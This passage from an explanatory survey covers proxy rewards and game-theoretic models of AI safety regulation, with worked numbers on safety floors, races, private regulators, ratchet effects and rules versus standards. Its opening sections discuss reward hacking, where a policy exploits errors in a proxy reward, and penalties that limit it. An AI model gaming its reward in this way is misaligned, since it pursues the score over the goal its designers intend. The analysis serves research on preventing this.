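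Small errors in a reward can cause large losses. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 per step, to reach a goal worth a large amount M. It must then spend a very long time in a state worth nothing. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, staying there forever yields a higher average proxy reward than reaching the goal, while the true reward is −1 at every step.

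Errors in a proxy reward can do harm even without reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy can drift towards a bad answer and stall there if the proxy reward for that answer is above the policy's current average but below the best answer's. This can happen even though the proxy still ranks the best answer first, so a poor result doesn't prove that an agent has exploited its score.

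### Staying close to known behaviour

The correlation that defines a proxy in *Correlated Proxies* also leads to a guarantee. Let r, which must be above 0, be that correlation over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking here means ending up with less true reward than the base policy. Let G be the proxy's gain over the base policy and T the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations measured under the base policy. The guarantee is

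$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. If the base policy chooses each of two actions half the time and the new one always takes the first, χ² is 1. If the base policy takes the first action 20% of the time instead, χ² is 4.

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. A divergence of 4 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.25. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the worst case over every reward with the same correlation, mean and variance. That worst case is a gain of 0.8 at the smaller divergence and a loss of 0.24 at the larger one, so the first bounds are nearly exact only at the larger divergence.

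This protection has several limitations. The designer needs to know r, though she cannot observe the true reward directly. She also needs to estimate occupancies, which takes an extra network trained to tell the two policies apart. The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does, because the correlation places no limit on how bad unseen behaviour might be. Improvement is also not guaranteed, since the right-hand side may stay below zero for every policy except the base one.

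The usual KL penalty on a policy's choices cannot replace the occupancy penalty in long tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the base policy's but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are equivalent when a language model writes a single answer.

How much true reward the designer gives up varies by task. *Correlated Proxies* reports that policies trained with the χ² penalty on occupancies closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward in a traffic simulation, and 11% in a pandemic simulation. Both figures use the best penalty strength found, a choice that requires access to the true reward.

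### Predictions to test

The models support four predictions that controlled experiments, and partly also field studies of regulated firms, can check:

1. As a follower optimizes harder, quality that the score leaves out should fall behind quality that it covers. The exception is unscored quality that comes from the same effort as scored quality, as with the two kinds of teaching that support each other.
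2. With a fixed score, the gap between what a follower achieves and what it could achieve should widen as it becomes more capable. The true result itself should fall only where scored and unscored qualities compete for the same resources and the trade keeps getting worse. Where neglect merely leaves a quality undeveloped, stronger followers should still do better.
3. Extending a score to a neglected quality should reduce the distortion if the new weight is roughly right. Wang and Huang propose giving one base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality of work that no score covers, which they expect to decline.
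4. Stopping early, or penalizing distance from known behaviour, should preserve the early gains and prevent the later fall, at the price of lower results whenever the proxy was sound. In long tasks, a penalty on the situations a policy reaches should protect better than one on its individual choices.

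## Safety regulation when developers respond

A government that regulates AI can set a minimum level of safety, a penalty or a reward. Developers read the rule and then choose how much to spend on safety, how fast to build, or whether to build at all. The models in this section cover a single round, so the regulator doesn't revise its rule after seeing how developers respond.

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, model AI regulation as a Stackelberg game between regulators and firms, whose aims differ but are not opposed. Firms want returns from AI, and regulators want to limit the risks without discouraging innovation. Either side can lead. Zhang and colleagues assign one order of moves to civil uses and the other to safety-critical and military uses, and suggest that the choice could also depend on how capable the systems are. The framework is general,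 though, and predicting how firms would respond to a given rule requires a more specific model.

### A floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* supplies such a model. A general-purpose developer builds an AI system and brings it to safety level s₁. A specialist adapts the system to some use, such as medical screening, and may raise its safety further, to s₂. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the two developers share it. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the revenue is 4 per unit of safety and they split it equally:

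$$U_{\text{general}} = 2s_2 - s_1^2, \qquad U_{\text{specialist}} = 2s_2 - (s_2 - s_1)^2.$$

The specialist moves last. Each unit of safety it adds brings it 2, and its marginal cost reaches 2 once it has added 1 unit, so it adds 1 unit whatever level it starts from. The general-purpose developer foresees this. All the safety it adds carries through to the final product, so it also adds 1 unit. Without rules, safety is 1 after the first stage and 2 at the end, and each developer earns 4 − 1 = 3.

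Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 1.9 for the specialist alone, which is below the 2 the product already reaches. Final safety falls to 1.9, because the general-purpose developer now earns more by investing nothing. If it invests nothing, the specialist can bring the product from 0 to 1.9 by itself and earn 3.8 − 3.61 = 0.19, or give up and earn nothing, so it complies. The general-purpose developer then collects 3.8 at no cost, compared with 3 without the floor.

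Any floor between 1.5 and 2 has this effect. If the floor is below 1.5, the general-purpose developer earns more by continuing to invest 1 unit. The paper proves that every game of this form with quadratic costs has a range of floors that backfire, as long as both sides get some of the revenue. The range widens as the general-purpose developer's share grows.

| Floor on general-purpose developer | Floor on specialist | s₁ | s₂ | General-purpose developer earns | Specialist earns |
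|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| none | 4 | 1.17 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A strong floor on the specialist raises safety, but the general-purpose developer gets all the gains. With a floor of 4, the general-purpose developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from quitting. The specialist then earns exactly 0 whether it stays or quits, and the result depends on it staying. Zhang and colleagues' framework likewise assumes that followers break ties in the leader's favour.

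The paper also simulates 49,686 games in which developers invest in performance as well as safety. Backfiring occurred under all three methods of bargaining over revenue. When only the specialist faced a safety floor, the general-purpose developer put its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

A safety floor can backfire only if the developers would have invested in safety without it. In these examples, they would because customers pay for safety. If customers didn't, neither developer would invest without a rule, and no floor could reduce safety below zero. The warning therefore applies more to harms that already lose companies business, such as a chatbot insulting customers, than to harms that fall on outsiders.

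### Binding developers to each other

The last row of the table is better for everyone. Both developers earn 4 instead of 3, and safety doubles. They can't reach this outcome without a rule, because each unit of safety brings in 4 but the developer that adds it receives only 2. They could promise each other that the general-purpose developer will raise safety to 2 and the specialist will then raise it to 4. But once the general-purpose developer has invested its 2 units, the specialist earns 5 by adding 1 unit and 4 by adding the promised 2. The general-purpose developer would be left with 2, so it doesn't invest that much.

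The floors solve this by making both promises enforceable. A floor on the specialist alone would let the general-purpose developer cut back, as in the third row, and a floor on the general-purpose developer alone would make it lose money while the specialist benefits. In the example, floors of 1 + e and 2 + 2e give each developer 3 + 2e − e². Both gain for any e between 0 and 2, and they gain most at e = 1. The paper proves that small joint increases of this kind help both developers whenever they share the revenue.

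In Stackelberg's own model, commitment helps the leader at the follower's expense. Here the regulator commits, and the developers benefit because they can't commit to each other. The paper suggests this may be one reason companies openly ask for regulation. But the regulator in its model has no payoff. A regulator that cared only about safety could raise final safety to 8 before either developer quit, leaving both with nothing, so companies that ask for safety floors have reason to care who sets the level.

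### When a weak floor does nothing

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar chain and finds instead that a safety floor never reduces total investment, whether it applies to the provider of a language model or to the firms that buy access. One provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. The provider invests in safety first, then each firm negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training and competes for customers.

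Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest that the costs matter most. In the earlier example, the specialist adds 1 unit whatever it receives, so if the first developer does less, the product ends up less safe. In Tsoy's model, each firm aims for a fixed total and makes up any shortfall without being required to. If that total is worth 100 units of training data, the firm adds 70 when the provider's work counts for 30, and 90 when it counts for only 10. A floor of 90 on the total therefore changes nothing, but a floor of 120 raises it to 120.

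The right model depends on whether specialists work harder when they start from a less safe system. Both papers are theoretical and have no data on this. A regulator who doesn't know which model is right can avoid setting safety floors just below what the market already delivers, since such floors have no effect in one model and cause harm in the other.

Tsoy also compares alternatives to a safety floor. Fines for accidents raise safety investment by making safety more valuable to firms. Like floors and audits, they cut profits, and if they are too strict, firms may refuse to use the model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but cost the regulator money. Subsidizing firms raises total safety investment if they still do some safety work of their own, but if the provider does all of it, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Tsoy assumes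 perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Penalties and rewards in a race

Rival developers race each other, unlike developers in a supply chain, who depend on each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams competing for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions moves s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

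Suppose s is 1.5 and the risk is 50%. Measured as a share of the prize per unit of time, two safe teams expect 0.5 each, and two unsafe teams expect 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one expects 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the safe one gets nothing. Each team does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both are unsafe and end up worse off than if both had been safe. The specialist would break its promise for much the same reason.

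Han and colleagues model teams that copy whichever strategy earns more. At this speed, safe development spreads by itself only if the risk is above 78%. Below 33%, the teams are collectively better off developing unsafely. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone developed safely, but they drift towards everyone developing unsafely.

The incentives in this model come from the competitors. A safe team can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it. Penalties work in more conditions than rewards. If a safe team can stop an unsafe rival, even when doing so also stops the safe team, its strategy prevails against unsafe development across the whole range from 33% to 78%. Rewards help only when they speed up the recipient more than they slow the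 giver. If a reward adds 3 to a rival's speed and reduces the giver's by 1.5, the 78% threshold falls to 44%. Teams that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so few teams keep offering it.

When the risk is below 33%, strong penalties that are easy to impose suppress fast development that the teams as a group would prefer. Rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties once it is known to be high. This advice considers only the teams' own payoffs. If a disaster also hurts people outside the race, some of what is over-regulation in the model is justified.

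The teams in this model are either always safe or always unsafe, but people seem to be more flexible. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A penalty that slows a developer also puts it behind, so it might provoke some of the unsafe development it is meant to deter. The experiment did not test this, and its participants were not running AI companies.

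Rivals may sometimes slow down without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can each choose any speed, from a pause to full racing, at every moment. They can sustain a safe pace more easily when safety research moves faster, when the danger is greater and when they care more about the future. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, according to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring firms to disclose their capabilities could therefore help them restrain each other, even without a speed limit.

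### Paying private regulators

In a proposal called regulatory markets, the government sets safety targets and requires each AI company to hire a private regulator to check whether the company meets the targets. This adds a layer of leaders and followers. The government chooses how to pay the regulators. The regulators then choose how much to invest in detecting unsafe behaviour, and the companies see that investment before deciding how safe to be.

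Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, add private regulators to the race model and compare two ways of paying them. A bounty pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays it regardless, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. In their main example, the payment is 1.2, and a good regulator spends 1 more than a poor one. The good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while the poor one never does.

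| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Under a bounty, a good regulator deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues expect such complacent regulators to miss new risks, and compare them to credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis. Under the vigilant incentive, good regulators earn more whenever companies respond to them (the first row), as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being good.

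The second row shows a weakness of this scheme. If companies become safe out of habit, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so regulators let their standards slip and unsafe behaviour can return. In simulations by Bova and colleagues, many but not all regulators invested in detection in the range of risks where it mattered.

A government that did the checking itself, with the same 60% detection rate, removed unsafe behaviour from that range. It also kept punishing companies in low-risk cases, whereas private regulators stopped investing where they couldn't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues prefer the market of private regulators for this reason, though they find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large, for example 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early.

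The vigilant scheme relies on the government finding the unsafe companies that private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this requires strong government monitoring. But a government that can monitor companies this well has less need of private regulators. If it can't, it has no way to take back the payments made to poor regulators.

### Costs, tests and motives

Most of these models assume that the regulator knows the developers' costs and revenue. Suppose that in the first example it thinks each unit of safety brings in 3.6, when the true figure is 4. It calculates that the product would reach a safety level of 1.8 without a rule, so it sets a floor of 1.9 on the specialist. The product would actually have reached 2, and the floor lowers safety. A floor of 2.5 would have raised safety under either figure, so uncertainty about costs and revenue is a reason to leave a margin,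 as it was for the designer choosing a bonus.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies a regulator who knows less about each AI model than its provider does. The regulator offers a menu of licences whose value depends on evidence about the model, and each provider picks the best one for its model or stays out of the market. For example, suppose a licence is worth 10 if the model passes an audit and nothing if it fails, and entering the market costs 6. A provider whose model passes 90% of the time expects 9 and enters, while one whose model passes half the time expects 5 and stays out. The paper warns that providers can get around such a rule by combining evidence from different models. A provider that used the safer model for half its business and the riskier one for the other half would pass 70% of audits, expect 7 and enter with both.

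Such a menu works only as well as the evidence it relies on. The backfiring model applies its floors to safety itself, but a real floor applies to a test score or a documented procedure. Developers will then put their effort into whatever the test covers, as the multitask model predicts, and may neglect the rest. The floors of 2 and 4 that helped both developers would then guarantee a test score of 4, and true safety could be lower.

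Regulators can also have aims of their own. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game in which regulators earn more when people trust and use AI, for instance because taxes on AI products fund them. These regulators gain from adoption even if the products are unsafe. Some users in the game trust AI only if the regulators have a good reputation, which gives regulators a reason to be strict, but the game assumes that everyone can see that reputation in advance. Private regulators face a similar temptation to be lenient. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably.

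## Regulators who cannot bind their future decisions

The single-round models of regulation leave out what happens when developers expect the regulator to amend its rule later. Economists have studied two forms of this problem. In time inconsistency, a plan that was best when the government announced it stops being best once others have acted on it. In the ratchet effect, firms perform below their ability because good performance would lead the regulator to raise their requirements later.

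### Plans that stop being worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain. Once houses stand there, its best course is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government has to pay for the dams. It could prevent this with a law against building there, but not by announcing that it will never build dams, because nobody would believe the announcement.

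Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone can use it freely. But if governments always allowed this, there would soon be fewer new inventions, so they promise inventors protection for a fixed number of years.

The policymaker in these examples is neither short-sighted nor badly informed. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so conflicting interests are not the cause. The cause is that people make some decisions early, based on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Let S be society's welfare, x₁ and x₂ people's earlier and later decisions, and π₂ the later policy. A policymaker who picks the best π₂ for the situation she finds leaves out this term:

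$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The factor in front measures how much the expected policy changes people's earlier decisions, and the bracket measures how much those decisions matter to society. Her choice is best overall only if one of the two is zero.

Applying Kydland and Prescott's argument to AI is an inference, since they did not write about AI. Suppose that releasing a new model is worth 5, all of it to the developer. An unsafe model causes an expected harm of 3 to other people. Safety work during development costs the developer 2 and removes the harm. If the regulator can bind itself to block unsafe models, the developer earns 3 with the safety work and nothing without it, so it does the work and society gains 5 − 2 = 3.

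If the regulator can't bind itself, the developer can skip the safety work and present a finished, unsafe model. Blocking the model would give society 0 and releasing it would give 5 − 3 = 2, so a regulator who wants the best for society allows the release. The developer foresees this and skips the work, earning 5 instead of 3, while society gets 2 instead of 3.

| Expected harm of an unsafe model | Society's gain from releasing it | Society's gain if the safety work comes first | Does the regulator allow it once it exists? | Does the developer do the safety work? |
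|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 6 | −1 | 3 | No | Yes |

In the first row, skipping the work is the right choice. In the last row, the regulator would block the model anyway, so it needs no commitment. The ban lacks credibility only for harms between 2 and 5, which are large enough to justify prevention but too small to justify giving up a finished model. That range can grow if customers come to depend on a type of model. If its release becomes worth 7, the regulator will also allow a model with an expected harm of 6.

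The example assumes that the safety work has to be done before the model exists. If the developer could add it afterwards for less than 3, the regulator would order it to, and the threat would be credible. Time inconsistency is therefore most serious for measures that are expensive to add later, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which would then require retraining the model.

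The ban doesn't need to be certain, either. A developer who expects the regulator to block an unsafe model with probability p earns 5(1 − p) on average by skipping the work, which is less than 3 whenever p is above 40%. Making the regulator's threat somewhat more believable can therefore change what developers do.

### Why good performers hold back

Many planners and employers raise a target once somebody has met it. According to Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, a firm whose targets are set this way must weigh a higher reward now against more ambitious targets later.

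Suppose a capable AI developer can exceed today's safety requirement at an extra cost of 1 and receive a bonus of 1.5, perhaps as faster approval or extra customers. The regulator then makes the higher level mandatory in the next period, when it again costs the developer 1 but brings no bonus. If the developer gives the next period a weight w relative to the present, it gains 0.5 now and loses w later, so it meets only the current requirement whenever w is above one half. If the higher level stays mandatory for good, the later costs add up to w/(1 − w), and the threshold falls to one third.

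Weitzman assumes that the firm knows in advance how the planner will revise targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, drop this assumption. Their planner doesn't know whether a firm is highly productive and may set new terms after seeing its output. A productive firm can pretend to be less productive to get easier terms later. The planner can respond by offering a larger bonus in the first period than would be best in a single period, so that the firm loses more by pretending. In the AI example, a developer with w = 0.9 would exceed the requirement only for a bonus above 1.9. The planner's best choice may be to set terms so demanding that the less productive firm stops producing.

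*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) allows a continuous range of abilities and proves that no first-period scheme can get every type of firm to reveal its ability. The proof works because a firm loses very little by pretending to be slightly less able than it is. Suppose that one unit of a manager's effort lowers the firm's costs by one unit, that the manager's disutility from e units of effort is e²/2, and that the regulator pays 1 for each unit of cost saved. The manager does best with an effort of 1. Reducing effort to 0.9 lowers the payment by 0.1 and the disutility by 0.095, so the manager loses only 0.005 by pretending.

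The regulator now believes the firm is 0.1 less efficient than it is. In the second period it sets a target that such a firm could reach with an effort of 1, and pays 0.5 to cover that effort. The firm actually reaches the target with an effort of 0.9, which costs 0.405, and keeps 0.095. This is 19 times what the pretence cost, so pretending is profitable even for a firm that cares little about the future.

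Laffont and Tirole show that if the regulator could commit, it would offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first, so the firm would have no reason to hide its ability. Without that commitment, the regulator does better by using the information once the firm has revealed it. The ratchet effect is therefore a case of time inconsistency.

In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed a substantial ratchet effect that nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. A worker who has shown ability can move to another employer, but a developer usually can't switch regulators, because it has to satisfy whichever one governs the market it wants to sell in.

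### State-of-the-art duties, capability triggers and unwanted results

A law or a court may hold developers to the state of the art, meaning the best current practice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, to encourage developers to compete on safety. The paper does not discuss the ratchet effect, but the model above suggests that it would discourage such competition, because a developer that adopts a costly safeguard leads courts to expect that safeguard from it later.

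The strength of this pull depends on whose practice sets the standard. If it is the best developer's, that developer bears the full later cost of 1 and holds back as before. If it is the average of five developers, one developer exceeding the requirement raises the next requirement by only a fifth as much. That developer gains 0.5 now and loses at most 0.2 later, so it exceeds the requirement. But if all five do this, each loses the full 1, so as a group they would rather hold back whenever w is above one half. If there are only a few leading developers, they might manage to hold back together.

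A leader may also want a higher standard because its rivals must meet it too. If their extra costs bring the leader business worth 0.6, its later loss falls from 1 to 0.4 and it no longer has a reason to hold back.

Standards that depend on competitors can fall as well as rise. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines companies that judge a model's risk relative to rivals' models. It warns that one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to do the same. Safeguards could also erode in small steps that nobody notices.

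Many leading AI companies have published what METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls frontier safety policies, protocols for keeping the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. Some require stricter safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. These capability triggers give developers a reason to understate a model's capabilities or test it less thoroughly.

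At least one developer has acknowledged something similar. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI company Anthropic gave perverse incentives around its higher capability thresholds as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The person who led the rewrite says in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". This resembles the ratchet effect, but Anthropic had set the triggers for itself, and they responded to danger rather than good performance.

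The evidence that firms avoid unwelcome information is more direct, though it comes mostly from legal practice outside AI. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw may later persuade a jury. They conclude that companies will tend to suppress such records unless a law requires them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised a similar concern about disclosing a risk before anyone has found a way to reduce it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to disclose tests that show weak safeguards. These arguments are about incentives and don't measure how often developers avoid a test.

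Suppose a test costs 0.2 and has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous capability, which would trigger safeguards costing 2. A developer expects to pay 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 if it runs the test and nothing if it doesn't. The regulator can reverse this incentive by requiring the safeguards for every untested model. Skipping the test then costs 2, so the developer prefers to test. But it would prefer a weak test that finds nothing and costs only 0.2, so the regulator also needs outside testers or rules about how thorough a test must be.

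### Ways to make a promise hold

Conitzer requires a commitment to be absolute, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also counts arrangements that only leave a party worse off if it breaks its word. Legislatures can repeal most laws, so in practice the remedies discourage reversals without ruling them out. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. They also prefer simple rules, because people can see at once when a policymaker departs from them.

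Fixed review dates apply the same idea to the ratchet effect. If the regulator promises not to raise the requirement for two periods, the developer in the example gains the 0.5 twice before it loses 1, so it exceeds the requirement for any w below 1, as long as the regulator takes both periods into account. If the regulator looks only at the most recent results, the developer will hold back as the review approaches. The requirement may also become outdated during the two periods.

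The government could also delegate the decision to an independent body that gives more weight to harm. If the body counts harm double, it values releasing the unsafe model at 5 − 6 = −1. It would block the model, so the developer does the safety work and society gets 3. But if no safety work could have removed the harm, the body would wrongly block a model with a net benefit to society of 2. The legislature can also overrule the body or rewrite its mandate, though it would have to do so openly.

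With liability, the regulator doesn't need to block anything. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it earns 5 − 3 = 2 by skipping the safety work and 3 by doing it. The threat of liability is also easier to believe than the threat of a ban, because blocking the model would leave society worse off by 2, whereas compensation only moves money between parties. Liability fails when the developer can't pay. An expected harm of 3 could be a 1% chance of a disaster that does 300 in harm. A company with assets of 100 expects to pay only 1, so it earns 4 by skipping the work.

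Liability also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop suggested safe harbours, which give legal protection to those who disclose a risk. A safe harbour should cover only the disclosure, because excusing the harm itself would remove the reason to do the safety work.

A regulator with many models to judge has its reputation to consider. If it gives in once, it gains 2 now, but every later developer skips the safety work and society gets 2 per model instead of 3. Under these assumptions, the regulator holds firm if it gives each period at least two thirds of the weight of the one before. A government that uses a weight of 0.9, but has an even chance of losing office each period, has an effective weight of only 0.45 if it cares only about results while in power, so it gives in. Laffont and Tirole also assume that one administration cannot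 bind the next. For example, a 2023 US order on sharing safety details with the government lapsed, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to the change of administration.

Grandfathering exempts existing models or developers from later rules. It weakens the ratchet effect, because developers can reveal what they can do without facing a higher requirement as a result. It also protects incumbents from new competitors, who have to meet that requirement. But it worsens time inconsistency, because a promise to exempt existing models gives developers a reason to finish unsafe ones before the rule arrives, just as a promise of dams encourages people to build on the flood plain. A regulator could instead exempt developers from requirements prompted by their own good results, while still applying rules against known harms to existing models.

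Developers could also bind themselves if somebody else enforces their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which teams can sign a binding agreement to act safely and face sanctions if they break it. The paper finds that such agreements lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario it considers for a short race. A single developer whose model harms only outsiders has less reason to sign, since in the earlier example it would earn 3 instead of 5.

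### When knowledge changes quickly

A commitment can bind a regulator to a mistake. Suppose a binding rule requires a particular safety measure that may not work on newer models. If the measure fails, society pays for it and still suffers the harm, so its payoff is 5 − 2 − 3 = 0. Without a commitment, the payoff is 2. If the chance of failure is one third, the binding rule is worth ⅔ × 3 = 2 on average, the same as no commitment, and if the chance is higher, the rule is worse. A rule that bans unsafe models without naming a measure would avoid this problem, but somebody then has to decide what counts as unsafe, and developers can hope that the decision will go their way.

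In principle, the regulator could announce in advance how the rule will change with the evidence. In a 1983 report, an earlier version of their paper, Freixas and colleagues note that a planner that can commit never does worse than one that can't, because it can always commit to what it would have done anyway. But they add that the planner would have to specify its future schemes for everything it might learn. For AI, this would include capabilities and safety methods that nobody has thought of yet.

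*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) makes a formal case for learning about an algorithm's harm before deciding whether to allow it. The regulator in the model is uncertain how much harm an algorithm will do. It can release the algorithm immediately or first test it in a controlled setting, then release or withdraw it. Such trials are good at finding harms that developers could not have foreseen, but they don't solve the commitment problem when the harm depends on earlier safety work. If a trial showed an expected harm of 3 in the earlier example, the regulator would still prefer release, and the developer would know this before deciding whether to do the safety work.

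A group of researchers argues that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that this is a reason to wait before limiting what developers may do, but not before requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Those requirements are less burdensome and produce the evidence that later decisions need. Waiting is also risky, because by the time a regulator has learned enough, the industry may be powerful enough to block the rule.

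They also consider the objection that such reports could lead to stricter rules or liability later. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy should work. That may justify the later rules, but a developer that expects its reports to lead to costly requirements still has a reason to make them uninformative, even if those requirements would be good for society. One response is to let a separate technical body see the detailed results and pass only general findings to whoever sets the requirements. The regulator would know less when it set the next rule, but developers would have less reason to hide what they found. Workshop participants proposed a similar division to prevent misuse of the detailed results.

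## Rules versus standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, which state an aim and leave a judge or official to decide what it requires when reviewing what someone has done. "Drive no faster than 90 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A ban on unsafe models that names no safety measure is also a standard, because somebody has to decide later what counts as unsafe. Anyone who writes instructions for drivers, AI developers or AI systems has to choose between rules and standards, and followers respond to them differently.

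### The cost of deciding early or late

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by what they cost. With a rule, the lawmaker works out once what the law should require. With a standard, people work it out each time they decide how to act, perhaps by paying a lawyer, and a court works it out again when it judges them. Over n acts, a rule is cheaper in total when

$$W_R - W_S < n\,\big[(I_S - I_R) + q\,(J_S - J_R)\big].$$

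W is the cost of writing the law, I is a person's cost of learning what the law requires for one act, J is the cost of judging one act, and q is the share of acts that reach a court. The subscripts stand for rule and standard.

Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 more to write than a standard. Under the standard, advice costs 300 more per act and a court case costs 20,000 more, and 1% of acts reach a court. The standard then costs an extra 300 + 200 = 500 per act, so the rule pays for itself after 2,000 acts. If the acts are very different, though, a single rule will forbid some harmless ones and permit some harmful ones. If these errors cost 300 per act on average, the rule needs 5,000 acts to pay for itself. The lawmaker could reduce the errors by writing a more detailed rule, but Kaplow treats detail as a separate choice, because standards can also be simple or complex. He also expects people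 to follow rules more closely when they can learn cheaply what the rules require.

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that machines will change this comparison. A lawmaker could state a broad aim, and a prediction system could turn it into a specific instruction for each person's situation before they act. If this cut the extra cost of advice to 10 and of a court case to 1,000, the rule in the example would need 50,000 acts to pay for itself. However, machines may also make rules cheaper to write. If the extra cost of writing fell to 40,000, the threshold would return to 2,000. The argument also depends on the machine that advises people and the court that judges them interpreting the aim the same way.

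### Known and uncertain lines

Kaplow's comparison mostly concerns people who want to know what the law requires. Followers may also want to get as much as they can without breaking the law. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, describe a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Suppose x trains a day earn the railway 10x − x²/2 and cause expected damage of x²/2. Society does best at 5 trains a day, where the railway's gain from slightly more traffic equals the extra damage.

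If the court makes the railway pay for all the damage whenever it exceeds a known limit of 5 trains, the railway runs exactly 5. If the limit is 6, it runs 6. The railway runs as many trains as the rule allows, so a mistake in the limit leads directly to the wrong amount of traffic.

Now suppose the railway knows only a range in which the court will set the limit, with every point in the range equally likely. The table shows the traffic that earns the railway the most on average.

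| Where the limit may fall | Trains if the railway pays for all damage | Trains if it pays only for damage above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Between 0 and 10 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

In the middle column, exceeding the limit even slightly makes the railway liable for all the damage. When the limit is probably close to 5, running a little less traffic greatly reduces the chance of paying, so the railway is too cautious. When the limit could be almost anywhere, running less traffic hardly changes that chance, and the railway has a good chance of paying nothing, so it is not cautious enough. In the last column, the railway pays almost nothing for a slight violation, so uncertainty only makes it less careful.

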